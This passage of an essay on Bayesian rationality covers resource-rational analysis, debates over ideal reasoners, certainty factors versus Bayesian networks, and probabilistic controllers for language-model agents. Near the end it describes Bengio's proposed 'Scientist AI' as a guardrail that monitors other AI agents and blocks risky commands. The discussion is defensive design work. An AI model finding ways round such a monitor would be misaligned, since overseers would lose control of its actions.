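Running so few simulations may be reasonable, because running more would take more time and effort. Expected utility theory in its usual form leaves this out. Its ideal agent already knows which option is best, so deliberating could only waste time. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in 2020, therefore applies the theory to ways of thinking instead. On this account, the best way of thinking is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and effort it takes.

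Suppose that, given what a person can see, a tower has a 0.8 chance of falling, and it falls in each of the person's simulations with the same chance. Someone who runs one simulation and reports the result is right with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone who runs several and goes with the majority does better. If a right answer is worth 1 euro and each simulation costs 0.02 euros in effort, the results are:

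| Simulations | Chance of a right answer | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.665 |
| 7 | 0.780 | 0.640 |

A perfect Bayesian would always say that this tower will fall and would be right 80 percent of the time. Even so, running three simulations is best. If each simulation cost 0.03 euros, running only one would be best.

The same approach can explain anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just heard. A reasoner who starts from that number and improves the estimate in small steps should stop when the next step isn't worth the effort, and the estimate will often still be too close to the starting number.

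The psychologist calculates the best method, and the person under study could have acquired it through evolution or practice. Having to calculate it themselves before using it would be self-defeating, since that calculation is harder than the original problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about habits, that someone who brushes their teeth every morning without thinking may be maximising expected utility with very little mental effort.

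### Whether a good fit shows that people are rational

Levy argues that such models, however well they fit, can't show that people are rational. Probabilists require credences to follow Bayes' theorem exactly, and in these models, people's credences don't.

In the tower experiments, for example, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found in 2020 that people sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy. They judge it more probable that a tower will collapse *and* the red bricks will land in front of the blue ones than that it will collapse at all. Ilona Bass and colleagues later explained this error by supposing that people simulate only some of the bricks to save effort.

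Running too few simulations could have the same effect. Suppose a person runs three new simulations for each question, and the correct probabilities are 0.8 for a collapse and 0.7 for the combined event. The combined event will then get the higher estimate about 21 percent of the time. This couldn't happen if the person answered both questions from the same set of simulations, because the tower collapses in every simulation in which the combined event happens. A model can therefore use Bayesian methods throughout and still describe someone whose judgements are incoherent.

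Levy objects to the possible defence that people are at least approximately rational. Levy argues that a physicist who approximates something either deliberately chooses a method that takes less calculation or uses one that comes very close to the correct answer. People judging towers usually do neither, because they aren't trying to reduce calculation and they run far fewer simulations than a physicist would. A statistician who uses this method with enough samples approximates the Bayesian answer, but it doesn't follow that a mind using three samples comes close to it.

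Levy thinks that resource-rational analysis changes the question from whether people's credences are the right ones to whether people use their time and effort well, given what they want. A person can do well by that standard and still commit a fallacy. Levy would keep the stricter standard for some purposes, especially scientific reasoning.

That seems right, though it makes the negative conclusion less surprising, since people's uncertainty about the prime factors of 82,717 already shows that nobody is fully coherent. The models can still support the modest claim that people's judgements respond to evidence in roughly the right way. A good fit is stronger evidence for this claim if the researchers fixed the prior, the amount of noise and the number of simulations before they saw the answers.

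### Probability as a law

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that probability theory is much more than a useful model. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, he contrasts people who see Bayes' theorem as one tool among many with those who see it as a law that governs all the tools. Such a law sets a limit rather than giving instructions. No heat engine can be more efficient than an ideal engine running on the Carnot cycle, even if its designers have never heard of Carnot.

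Yudkowsky's other example is a maze, which has a shortest path whether or not anyone knows it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep their left hand on the wall, and should stick to that rule even if the maze's owner truthfully tells them that the next right turn is on the shortest path. If they took that turn and then went back to the rule, they might circle a detached piece of wall forever. But the shortest path still explains why a phone app that maps the maze could be an improvement.

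The law for evidence is that nobody can get more out of an observation than its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is on each hypothesis. The forager's pink spore print has a probability of 0.9 if the mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.05 if it is a death cap, so it multiplies the odds that the mushroom is a paddy straw by 18, from 4 to 1 to 72 to 1. Another forager might follow the rule "eat it if the print is pink" without ever thinking about probability, but the rule works as well as it does because of the same factor of 18. A rule based on a feature equally common in both species would be useless for telling them apart.

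This is a good explanation of why some rules of thumb work, but a critic of Bayesianism can accept it, because the 0.9 and 0.05 could be plain frequencies. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that no other update has a higher expected score. That is true if we calculate the expected score from the reasoner's own prior. But someone with a poor prior will also expect to do best by updating on it, and may do worse than someone who uses a sensible rule of thumb.

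*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* gives an example of a method whose success is explained more naturally without Bayesian inference. Statisticians often fit a straight line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The Gauss–Markov theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the errors, no other unbiased method in a broad class gives less variable estimates. The theorem doesn't involve a prior, and no genuine prior leads to exactly the same method, although a very spread-out one comes close. Describing the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference is possible but adds little to the explanation.

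### Advice from an ideal reasoner

Richard Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* questions whether an ideal reasoner can teach us anything about thinking. Ngo begins with Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that contains only a giant table of inputs and responses. Suppose the table lists the best action for every series of observations that would take less than a million years to make. Blockhead would then act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but we would learn almost nothing about intelligence by studying it, because it only looks up its responses.

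Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is similar. To be sure of including the true hypothesis, it would have to consider every possible universe. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, does this by using every possible computer program. To update on an observation, the ideal Bayesian would have to know how each universe had developed up to that moment. It would in effect be simulating them all, which is a different activity from thinking rather than just a better version of it.

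Ngo illustrates the problem with a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like the ideal and Bob keeps having to stop her. She proposes to:

- ignore evidence she already has, because an ideal reasoner has already taken it into account
- think up as many sceptical hypotheses as possible, such as a deceiving demon, because an ideal reasoner considers them all
- make each hypothesis a complete description of the universe
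- work out her credences to as many decimal places as she can
- be certain that she has observed whatever she thinks she has observed
- stop making predictions to test her hypotheses, because an ideal reasoner can update just as well afterwards.

Bob explains why each would be a mistake for someone with limited time and human biases. His remaining advice is to update often, think of degrees of belief as probabilities, start from base rates and take care with simple calculations. Alice answers that people who reject Bayesianism also use base rates and change their minds when the evidence changes.

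Yudkowsky could agree with Bob about all of this. Alice copies one feature of the ideal at a time, like the maze walker who takes one turn from the shortest path and then goes back to following the wall. The remaining dispute is whether knowing the ideal helps people find better methods. Yudkowsky says that the Carnot cycle draws engineers' attention to heat loss, and that Bayesian theory can be useful in the same way. Ngo accepts that credences should depend on priors and evidence, and that we should judge them by proper scoring rules, but he thinks each piece of Bayesian advice should be assessed on its own merits.

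A programmer who commented on Ngo's essay described a case that supports both of them. A company's spelling checker was in effect multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence, though nobody there realised it. Earlier programmers had raised the two quantities to different powers because this seemed to give better results. The commenter could see no Bayesian reason for the difference, investigated, and found that some of the test data had also been used to train the program. The commenter used Bayesian theory to work out where to look, but the fault was an ordinary one that any statistician would recognise, and the corrected program still raised both quantities to a power that Bayes' theorem doesn't include.

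### Small worlds

Savage's theory derives credences and utilities from preferences, but he was more cautious about it than many of his followers. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner quote his warning in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* that the theory describes ideally consistent behaviour and should not "be taken too literally". Taken literally, it would have people choose a single plan for the rest of their lives that allowed for everything that might happen. Savage called this ridiculous and thought that even a picnic was too complicated to plan this way.

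He therefore restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified versions of decisions in which a person distinguishes only the states and outcomes that seem to matter. The cook with the sixth egg distinguishes two states, "good" and "rotten", and a few outcomes, such as a six-egg omelette. Each covers a huge number of more detailed possibilities. The omelette might burn, or a guest might be allergic to it, so what the theory treats as a final outcome is itself a gamble.

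In a small enough world, a person can be coherent, and logical omniscience is not a demanding requirement. But choosing the small world is difficult. Savage admitted that he couldn't give a rule for it and thought it might always depend on judgement and experience. The forager, for example, considers only paddy straws and death caps. If a poisonous species with pink spores also grows in the area, the credence of 0.986 in "paddy straw" may be far too high, and the forager can't discover this from within the small world.

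### Becoming slightly more coherent

The theorems that favour coherence compare coherent credences with incoherent ones. They don't imply that a smaller violation is better than a larger one, so they don't show that a person who can't be fully coherent should get as close as possible, even if that seems natural. Bruinsma and colleagues make the same complaint about statistics, where the usual arguments for Bayesian methods apply to exact calculations that statisticians can rarely carry out.

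Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.9 would make the commuter coherent, but if it rained, the total squared error would rise from 0.10 to 1.62.

Staffel has shown how to avoid this. Jackson explains that some goods are all or nothing, since the second-best applicant for a dream job gets none of it. Others come in degrees, such as knowing a foreign language. Staffel argues that coherence is one of these if people move straight towards the nearest coherent credences, using a measure of distance that matches their measure of accuracy. If accuracy is measured by squared error, the commuter's nearest coherent credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Halfway there, at 0.85 and 0.25, the squared error is already lower, both in the rain (0.085 instead of 0.10) and in the dry (1.285 instead of 1.30). A bettor's guaranteed winnings from the commuter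 on two 1-euro tickets fall from 0.20 euros to 0.10.

This is good advice only for someone with no reason to change one credence more than another. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he can choose between two bets:

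| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

If Joshua uses his credence of 0.2 in heads and weights tails by the remaining 0.8, F has an expected value of 3.8 and G of 4.6, so he correctly chooses G. With a credence of 0.5 in heads, he would value F at 3.5 and G at 2.5 and choose F. Becoming coherent in this way would lose him 0.8 on average. He should instead keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

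Staffel acknowledges such limits. Her theory evaluates people's credences but doesn't tell them how to change them. How they should do so depends on what else they know and whether the improvement is worth the effort. Konek adds that protection from Dutch books is a poor measure of how useful credences are, since a conspiracy theorist can be as well protected as an excellent forecaster. He proposes measuring how well credences guide choices instead, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, at least one way of becoming more coherent improves credences on both measures.

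New evidence raises a further problem. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the standard rule of conditionalization isn't defined for someone who starts with incoherent credences. Boris Babic still considers Bayesian updating a plausible rule for such people, but finds that it can increase or reduce their incoherence, depending on what they observe. Luck may then partly determine which of two people counts as more rational.

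Greater coherence can also lead to worse decisions. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, describes someone who always buys the cheapest automatic car and looks at safety only if two prices are exactly equal. This person's choices are transitive but silly. It would be more sensible to ignore price differences of less than $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases. Suppose there are three automatic cars:

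| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Under the better rule, the buyer chooses A over B and B over C, because the prices in each pair are close and the buyer goes by safety. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer chooses C over A, which completes a cycle.

A buyer with more time could avoid the cycle without going back to the silly rule, for instance by treating each star as worth $500. The adjusted prices of A, B and C are then $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300, which puts A first and C second. So the example shows that an easy improvement to a crude rule can introduce incoherence, but not that good decisions require it.

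The same thing can happen when people learn new methods. No single shortcut works well everywhere, so someone who has several will usually make better judgements, but is also more likely to get conflicting answers. This would help to explain a puzzle that Thorstad raises in *Accuracy and Coherence*, which is that humans are the most sophisticated animals and also by far the least coherent, whereas finding incoherence in a rat is scientifically noteworthy.

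## The case for building machines on probability and utility

Psychologists have to account for people's shortcuts and inconsistencies, but engineers can decide what goes into a machine. Coherence is an obvious goal if a program can do the computation it requires, though many early AI researchers thought that no program could.

### Why early AI avoided probability

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, considered attaching a probability to every sentence in a program's memory and decided against it. They agreed that a program would eventually have to represent the probabilities of events. But people don't ordinarily have the information to put a number on every sentence, and McCarthy and Hayes couldn't see how a number would express someone's conviction about a sentence containing "all" or "some". They tentatively suggested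 using rules containing the word "normally" instead. For example, given the rule that a person who dials a friend's number normally gets through, a program could assume that a call would go through unless its memory contained a reason to think otherwise, such as a telephone fault.

Some medical programs used Bayes' theorem with two assumptions that reduced the number of probabilities needed. The first was that a patient had exactly one of the diseases on a list, and the second was that, among patients with the same disease, having one symptom did not make another more or less likely. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these assumptions made the programs practical but were often false. To avoid them, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan replaced probabilities with numbers called certainty factors in MYCIN, a program from the mid-1970s for diagnosing and treating meningitis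 and blood infections.

### How certainty factors worked and failed

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". An expert gave each rule a certainty factor from −1 to 1, for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the hypothesis. In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes is away from home when his neighbour Dr Watson phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes checks with Mrs Gibbons, who drinks occasionally but is far more reliable, and she reports the alarm too. Three rules cover the case:

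- If Watson reports the alarm, it is ringing: 0.5.
- If Mrs Gibbons reports the alarm, it is ringing: 0.9.
- If the alarm is ringing, there is a burglary: 0.99.

When two positive factors x and y support the same hypothesis, the combined factor is x + y − xy, so the factor for the alarm is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Factors along a chain multiply, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

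The method treats each rule as self-contained, as in logic. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, however we found out that they are parallel and whatever else we know. Uncertain rules don't behave like this. Suppose Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, then hears on the radio that there has been one. The earthquake would explain the ringing, so he should now think a burglary less likely. But the news also makes it more probable that the alarm really rang, and the third rule turns any extra belief in the alarm into extra belief in a burglary. With factors of 0.9998 for the step from newscast to earthquake and 0.95 for the step from earthquake to alarm, the method raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

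Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary would fix this case but cause an error in another. If nobody had phoned, the newscast should not change how likely Holmes thinks a burglary is, but the new rule would make him think it less likely. To get every case right, the program would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

Certainty factors also overcounted evidence from a common source. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. The formula gives them the same combined weight whether the reporters worked independently or all relied on one telephone interview.

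In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that the formulas had hidden assumptions about probability. A positive factor x can stand for evidence that multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 1/(1 − x). The two neighbours' reports then multiply the odds of the alarm by 2 and by 10, and the combined factor of 0.95 multiplies them by 20, as Bayes' theorem requires for independent evidence. The evidence has to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, which is a stronger assumption than the older medical programs made. Heckerman adds that the rules must form a tree, and that real applications rarely meet these conditions. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman. They concluded that a method based on probability overcomes many of the limitations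 of certainty factors.

### Cheeseman's defence of probability

The first conference on uncertainty in AI took place in 1985. According to *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Parsons, 2009), its organisers felt that the rest of the field was not giving their views on probability a fair hearing. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the many new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary, because "probability is all that is needed".

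Cheeseman thought that most objections came from treating probabilities as frequencies. A doctor may never have seen a patient with a particular combination of symptoms, and so have no frequency to consult, but can still have a credence. Cheeseman also appealed to Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from general conditions on plausibility.

One of Cheeseman's replies concerns a supposed paradox that MYCIN's designers had reported. An expert agreed that three laboratory observations gave a probability of 0.7 that a bacterium was a streptococcus, but was uneasy about concluding that they gave a probability of 0.3 that it wasn't. The expert said the observations were evidence for streptococcus, not against it. The designers concluded that a program should record evidence for and against a hypothesis separately. Cheeseman answered that they had forgotten the prior. If the prior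 for streptococcus is 0.01, the observations raise it to 0.7 and lower the probability of everything else from 0.99 to 0.3. The 0.3 is therefore consistent with the expert's view that the observations only support streptococcus.

Priors matter just as much to Mr Holmes. A certainty factor of 0.94 for a burglary means that the reports multiply the odds by about 17. If the prior was 1 in 10,000, the probability of a burglary is now only about 1 in 600.

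Cheeseman also answered the complaint that a single number can't show how well founded a credence is. Suppose a box prints decimal digits. Before seeing any, an observer has a credence of 0.1 that the next will be a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, the credence is still 0.1. What the observer has learned makes no difference to a single bet on the next digit, but it matters if the observer could look at more digits before betting, because a few more are now unlikely to change the credence much. A probability distribution over the digits' possible frequencies can represent how well founded the credence is.

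The statistician Dennis Lindley went further in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), challenging critics to find anything that another method could do and probability could not do better. Still, McCarthy and Hayes had complained that the numerical probabilities were missing, and Cheeseman proposed filling the gaps with the principle of indifference. That principle doesn't follow from the axioms, and it doesn't determine which facts about alarms and earthquakes a program needs.

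### How a network saves numbers

*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) dealt with both the number of probabilities and the connections between them. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of events, so for n yes-or-no events it has 2ⁿ entries. Mr Holmes's story has six such events, so a full table has 64 entries. Someone has to supply 63 of them, and the last follows because they add up to 1.

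Pearl's method starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs to each event from the events that directly influence it. In a Bayesian network, as these diagrams are now known, each event needs only a probability for every combination of its direct influences. Heckerman gives these numbers for Holmes:

| Event | Direct influences | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
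| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast | earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
| Watson's report | alarm | 0.8 with the alarm, 0.4 without |
| Mrs Gibbons's report | alarm | 0.4 with the alarm, 0.04 without |

That makes 12 numbers instead of 63. To recover any entry in the full table, the program multiplies one number for each event. For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no newscast and both reports is

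0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003.

The missing arrows make this possible. No arrow runs from the burglary to Watson's report, because a burglary affects what Watson says only by setting off the alarm.

Adding up the relevant entries and applying the ratio formula gives Holmes the following credences:

| What Holmes has heard | Alarm | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
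| The newscast only | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| Both neighbours | 0.17 | 0.0016 |
| Both neighbours and the newscast | 0.73 | 0.0006 |

By itself, the earthquake newscast does not change the probability of a burglary. Once both neighbours have reported the alarm, the newscast makes the alarm more probable and a burglary less probable. This requires no rule connecting earthquakes with burglaries. When evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another, the pattern is called explaining away, which certainty factors handled incorrectly.

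The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. Pearl and Russell point out in *Bayesian Networks* that if each event can have only a limited number of direct influences, the number of probabilities needed grows only in proportion to the number of events. Thirty events with at most two direct influences each need at most 120 probabilities instead of over a billion.

Experts can also provide these numbers more easily. Heckerman notes that doctors would rather estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom suggests a disease, which depends on how common all the possible diseases are. MYCIN's rules required the second kind of estimate. Pearl adds that people can usually say whether one thing affects another even when they hesitate to put a number on it. And if each local set of probabilities is coherent, the whole network is too, even if the expert chose the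 numbers carelessly.

Networks handle the problem of missing information that McCarthy and Hayes raised fairly well, provided that somebody knows roughly what causes what. They handle statements about "all" or "some" things less well, because an ordinary network covers a fixed list of events, such as this alarm and this burglary. Pearl and Russell reported only partial progress in combining networks with a language for general statements. Calculating exact answers in a large network can also take impractically long, so programs often estimate them by random sampling. Even so, Pearl and Russell say that networks quickly became the method of choice for uncertain reasoning in AI.

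### Deciding what to think about

A program that can derive what follows from its evidence still has to choose which consequences to derive. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, therefore argued that the theory of rational choice should be as important to AI as logic. Logic determines which inferences are sound, but the only advice Doyle could extract from it about which ones to make was "If it's sound, do it!" A program that followed this advice would spend most of its time on worthless conclusions, such as "it is raining or 2 + 2 = 4". The value of a conclusion depends on the question, how reliable the answer is and whether it arrives in time.

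Doyle also thought that goals, which AI programs commonly used, were too crude. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel has no basis for deciding whether to pay a toll to arrive ten minutes earlier. Utilities can provide one, but a designer has to be careful about whose utilities they are, since the program's preferences may differ from its user's or designer's.

A program, like a person with good habits, can choose well without calculating utilities. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational, and gives the example of a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes. He expected designers to prefer implicit rationality to explicit calculation where possible, because it usually takes less computation.

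The philosopher John Pollock also approached rationality by asking how to build an agent, but he began with reasons instead of credences. In an example from his *Rational Cognition*, a trusted friend says that it is raining. This makes it reasonable to believe that it is, but only defeasibly, which means that further information can undo the conclusion. If a second, equally trusted friend says that it isn't raining, a rational agent believes neither of them. Other information can cancel a reason without supporting the opposite conclusion. If a wall looks red, we have a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason but doesn't suggest that the wall is some other colour.

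A Bayesian agent would treat the two friends' reports as cancelling out and return to its prior, say 0.2. A probability is more helpful than suspended judgement to an agent that has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Pollock's agent has the advantage of not needing a prior for everything it might hear about, and it can still form beliefs about probabilities when it has reason to. Pollock didn't reject decision theory either. He thought people accept it because it matches their intuitions about examples, and he wanted to know why a well-designed agent should work that way.

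### Judging the program instead of the decision

If calculating takes time, an agent might first calculate whether a calculation is worth making, but that takes time too. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in the 1990s by judging a program as a whole. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would have a higher expected utility in a given range of environments.

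Suppose a machine has to sort one letter every second. An exact method reads 99 percent of addresses correctly but takes three seconds, so two letters in every three go unsorted and only 33 percent reach the right bin. A quick method gets 90 percent right. A third program uses the quick method and spends any spare time on the least legible addresses, which brings it to 95 percent. If these were the only programs available, the third would be bounded optimal. It will misread some letters that it could have read correctly with another half-second, but those mistakes are no reason to replace it.

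Under bounded optimality, a designer needs probabilities for the environments and utilities for the results to compare programs, but the best program need not contain either. It might be a table of reflexes or a network that learned by trial and error. Bounded optimality therefore supports using expected utility to evaluate designs, but leaves open whether a machine should calculate it. The standard is hard to meet because nobody can compare every program that a machine could run. Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to people.

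### A Bayesian controller for language models

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, differ from the programs Cheeseman and Pearl had in mind. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, admit that Bayesian methods have not yet brought major breakthroughs in training these models. They propose leaving the models as they are and applying probability and utility at the level above them.

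A coding assistant, for example, may use one model to write a function, another to review it, and an ordinary program to run tests. A controller has to choose which of these to call next and when to stop. Papamarkou and colleagues want the controller to have credences about whatever matters to the task, such as whether the code works, and to treat each model's output as evidence. A language model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for these credences because they are about the next word. A model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same answer, or give a very high probability to the next word of a wrong answer.

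Suppose the controller has a credence of 0.7 that some code is good. Shipping good code has a utility of 10, shipping bad code −20, and not shipping 0. The expected utility of shipping now is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1,

so the controller would ship. Now suppose that a perfect test is available at a cost of 1. The controller can ship the code if it passes and drop it if it fails, which gives

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

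A free test would give an expected utility of 7, so the controller should run the test if it lowers utility by no more than 6. This value of the information comes entirely from the 0.3 probability that the test changes the decision and saves 20. If bad code had a utility of only −2, the test would be worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the controller should ship the code without testing it.

Most evidence is less reliable than a perfect test. Suppose a reviewing model approves 90 percent of good code and 30 percent of bad code. Its approval triples the odds that the code is good, from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises the credence to 0.875. The perfect test would still be worth 0.125 × 20 = 2.5, more than it costs.

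But suppose the controller asks the same model again, and the model merely repeats itself. A controller that counted this as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 3 once more, to 21 to 1. It would then value the test at about 0.9 and skip it, which would be a mistake. This is the Chernobyl problem again, and using probabilities doesn't solve it automatically. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore raise the strength of each piece of evidence to a power:

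new credence ∝ old credence × (probability of the message)^α.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probability of the message is calculated separately for good and for bad code. If α is ½, each approval multiplies the odds by √3, so the two together multiply them by 3, which is correct in this case. The controller has to learn from past tasks both suitable values of α and how often each model approves good and bad code.

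Papamarkou and colleagues concede that developers commonly run such systems with prompts and fixed workflows, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities makes them perform worse, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They also concede that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can produce good decisions without explicit credences. They expect a Bayesian controller to be most useful when tasks are long, mistakes have serious consequences and there are many tools to choose from. They accept that calculating the exact value of information over a long series of calls is usually impossible, and suggest looking one step ahead.

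They report no measured gains, and their examples are starting points for a design. They call for benchmarks that would score a controller on its success, its costs and the accuracy of its credences. The arithmetic is sound for any controller with accurate credences, but only such tests can show whether real controllers' credences are accurate enough for them to beat a good fixed workflow.

### Credences without goals

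The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a machine on probability alone. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without pursuing any aims of its own. It would have two parts, a world model that represents theories about the world and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Ideally, both would be Bayesian. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both from scratch to approximate the credences that conditionalization would give.

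The system could speed up research, or it could act as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. Suppose an AI agent wants to run a command on a company's computers. The guardrail has a credence of 0.95 in a theory on which the command has a 0.001 chance of doing serious damage, and 0.05 in a theory on which the chance is 0.9. Its overall credence in damage is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.046.

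If the guardrail blocks anything above 0.01, it will block this command. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would let it through. The right threshold still depends on utilities, since it depends on how bad the damage would be and how useful the command is, but people would make that judgement.

Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid the dangers of machines that pursue goals. They argue that their system would have no freedom in choosing its output, because it could only give the best estimate of a conditional probability. Coherence matters here because, given a prior and some evidence, a question about probability has a single correct answer, which leaves the machine no room to prefer another. The exception is a question with inconsistent conditions, for which the ratio formula gives no answer, and the proposal includes extra safeguards for such cases. A trained network would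 only approximate the correct answers, however, so the argument also depends on its errors not serving some purpose.

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is developing the idea, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them when necessary. The system was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

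Even a perfect Bayesian guardrail would depend on its prior. If its credence in the second theory about the command had been 0.001 instead of 0.05, its credence in serious damage would have been about 0.002, and it would have let the command through and still been coherent.

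## The case that coherence leaves inductive inference unsolved

Critics of Bayesianism think all inductive inference depends on the prior as heavily as the guardrail's verdict does, because people who obey the axioms and conditionalize on the same data can draw almost any conclusion, depending on their priors.

### Three reasoners and a coin

Anna, Ben and Clara watch someone toss an unfamiliar coin ten times, and it lands heads every time. Each of them has used one rule from the start to set a credence in heads on the next toss:

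- Anna thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, so her credence is always 1/2.
- Ben uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). His credence is now 11/12.
- Clara reverses Laplace's rule and uses (tails so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Her credence is now 1/12.

All three are coherent. We can find a person's credence in a sequence by multiplying their credences in its successive results. Before the first toss, for example, Clara's credence in two heads is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and her credence in a head and then a tail is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Her credence is also 1/6 in two tails and 1/3 in a tail and then a head, so the four add up to 1. The credences also add up to 1 for longer sequences and for the other two people. All three also conditionalize, so nobody could make a Dutch book against any of them.

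Clara seems irrational, and she has certainly been a poor forecaster. Before the first toss, Ben's credence in ten heads in a row was 1/11, Anna's was 1/1,024 and Clara's was about 1 in 40 million. A referee who began with equal credence in the three rules would now have about 0.99 credence in Ben's. But Clara can answer that, by her way of reasoning, a long run of failures makes success more likely next time, and a referee with a different coherent prior could agree with her.

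Her pattern of reasoning is sometimes sensible. A card player who has seen ten red cards dealt from an ordinary pack should have a credence of only 16/42, or about 0.38, that the next one will be red. Expecting a change is right for cards and seems wrong for coins because of what we know about each.

### Hume, Goodman and Howson

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that nothing justifies treating the past as a guide to the future. We can imagine without contradiction a world in which every regularity suddenly breaks down, so logic can't rule it out. If we argue that the future will resemble the past because it usually has, we assume what we are trying to justify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this justification either circular or question-begging. Clara's defence of her rule is circular in the same way, but so is Ben's if he appeals to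 his past success.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman added that people who expect more of the same must first decide what counts as the same. Call a toss "hails" if it is one of the first ten and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. All ten tosses were hails, so Laplace's rule gives a credence of 11/12 that the next one will be too. But an eleventh toss that is hails lands tails, so someone who applied the rule to hails would have a credence of 1/12 in heads, exactly like Clara. Goodman's own example was "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. No axiom of probability favours "heads" over "hails", even though "hails" is obviously artificial.

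Howson (2000) argues in *Hume's Problem* that Hume was right. Besides data, a sound inductive inference needs at least one assumption that favours some of the possibilities consistent with the data over others. The axioms of probability are rules of consistency, like the rules of deductive logic. They help people work out what follows from such an assumption, but they can't justify it. On this view, Anna, Ben and Clara all reason soundly from different premises.

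Howson considers this a positive solution to the problem of induction because it explains what makes an inductive inference sound, though it doesn't settle whether to expect heads. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that it also fails on its own terms, because it requires a justification of conditionalization that doesn't depend on a justification of priors, and no such justification exists. The accuracy argument for conditionalization illustrates this worry. It calculates expected accuracy from a person's own prior, so it gives someone who has no reason to trust that prior little reason to conditionalize.

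### The Jaynesian defence

The physicist Edwin Jaynes hoped for more than Howson did. He treated probability as an extension of logic to cases of incomplete information, and thought that people with the same information should have the same credences. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, argues that this dissolves the problem of induction, because we only have to find the most consistent credences given what we know, not prove that the future will resemble the past.

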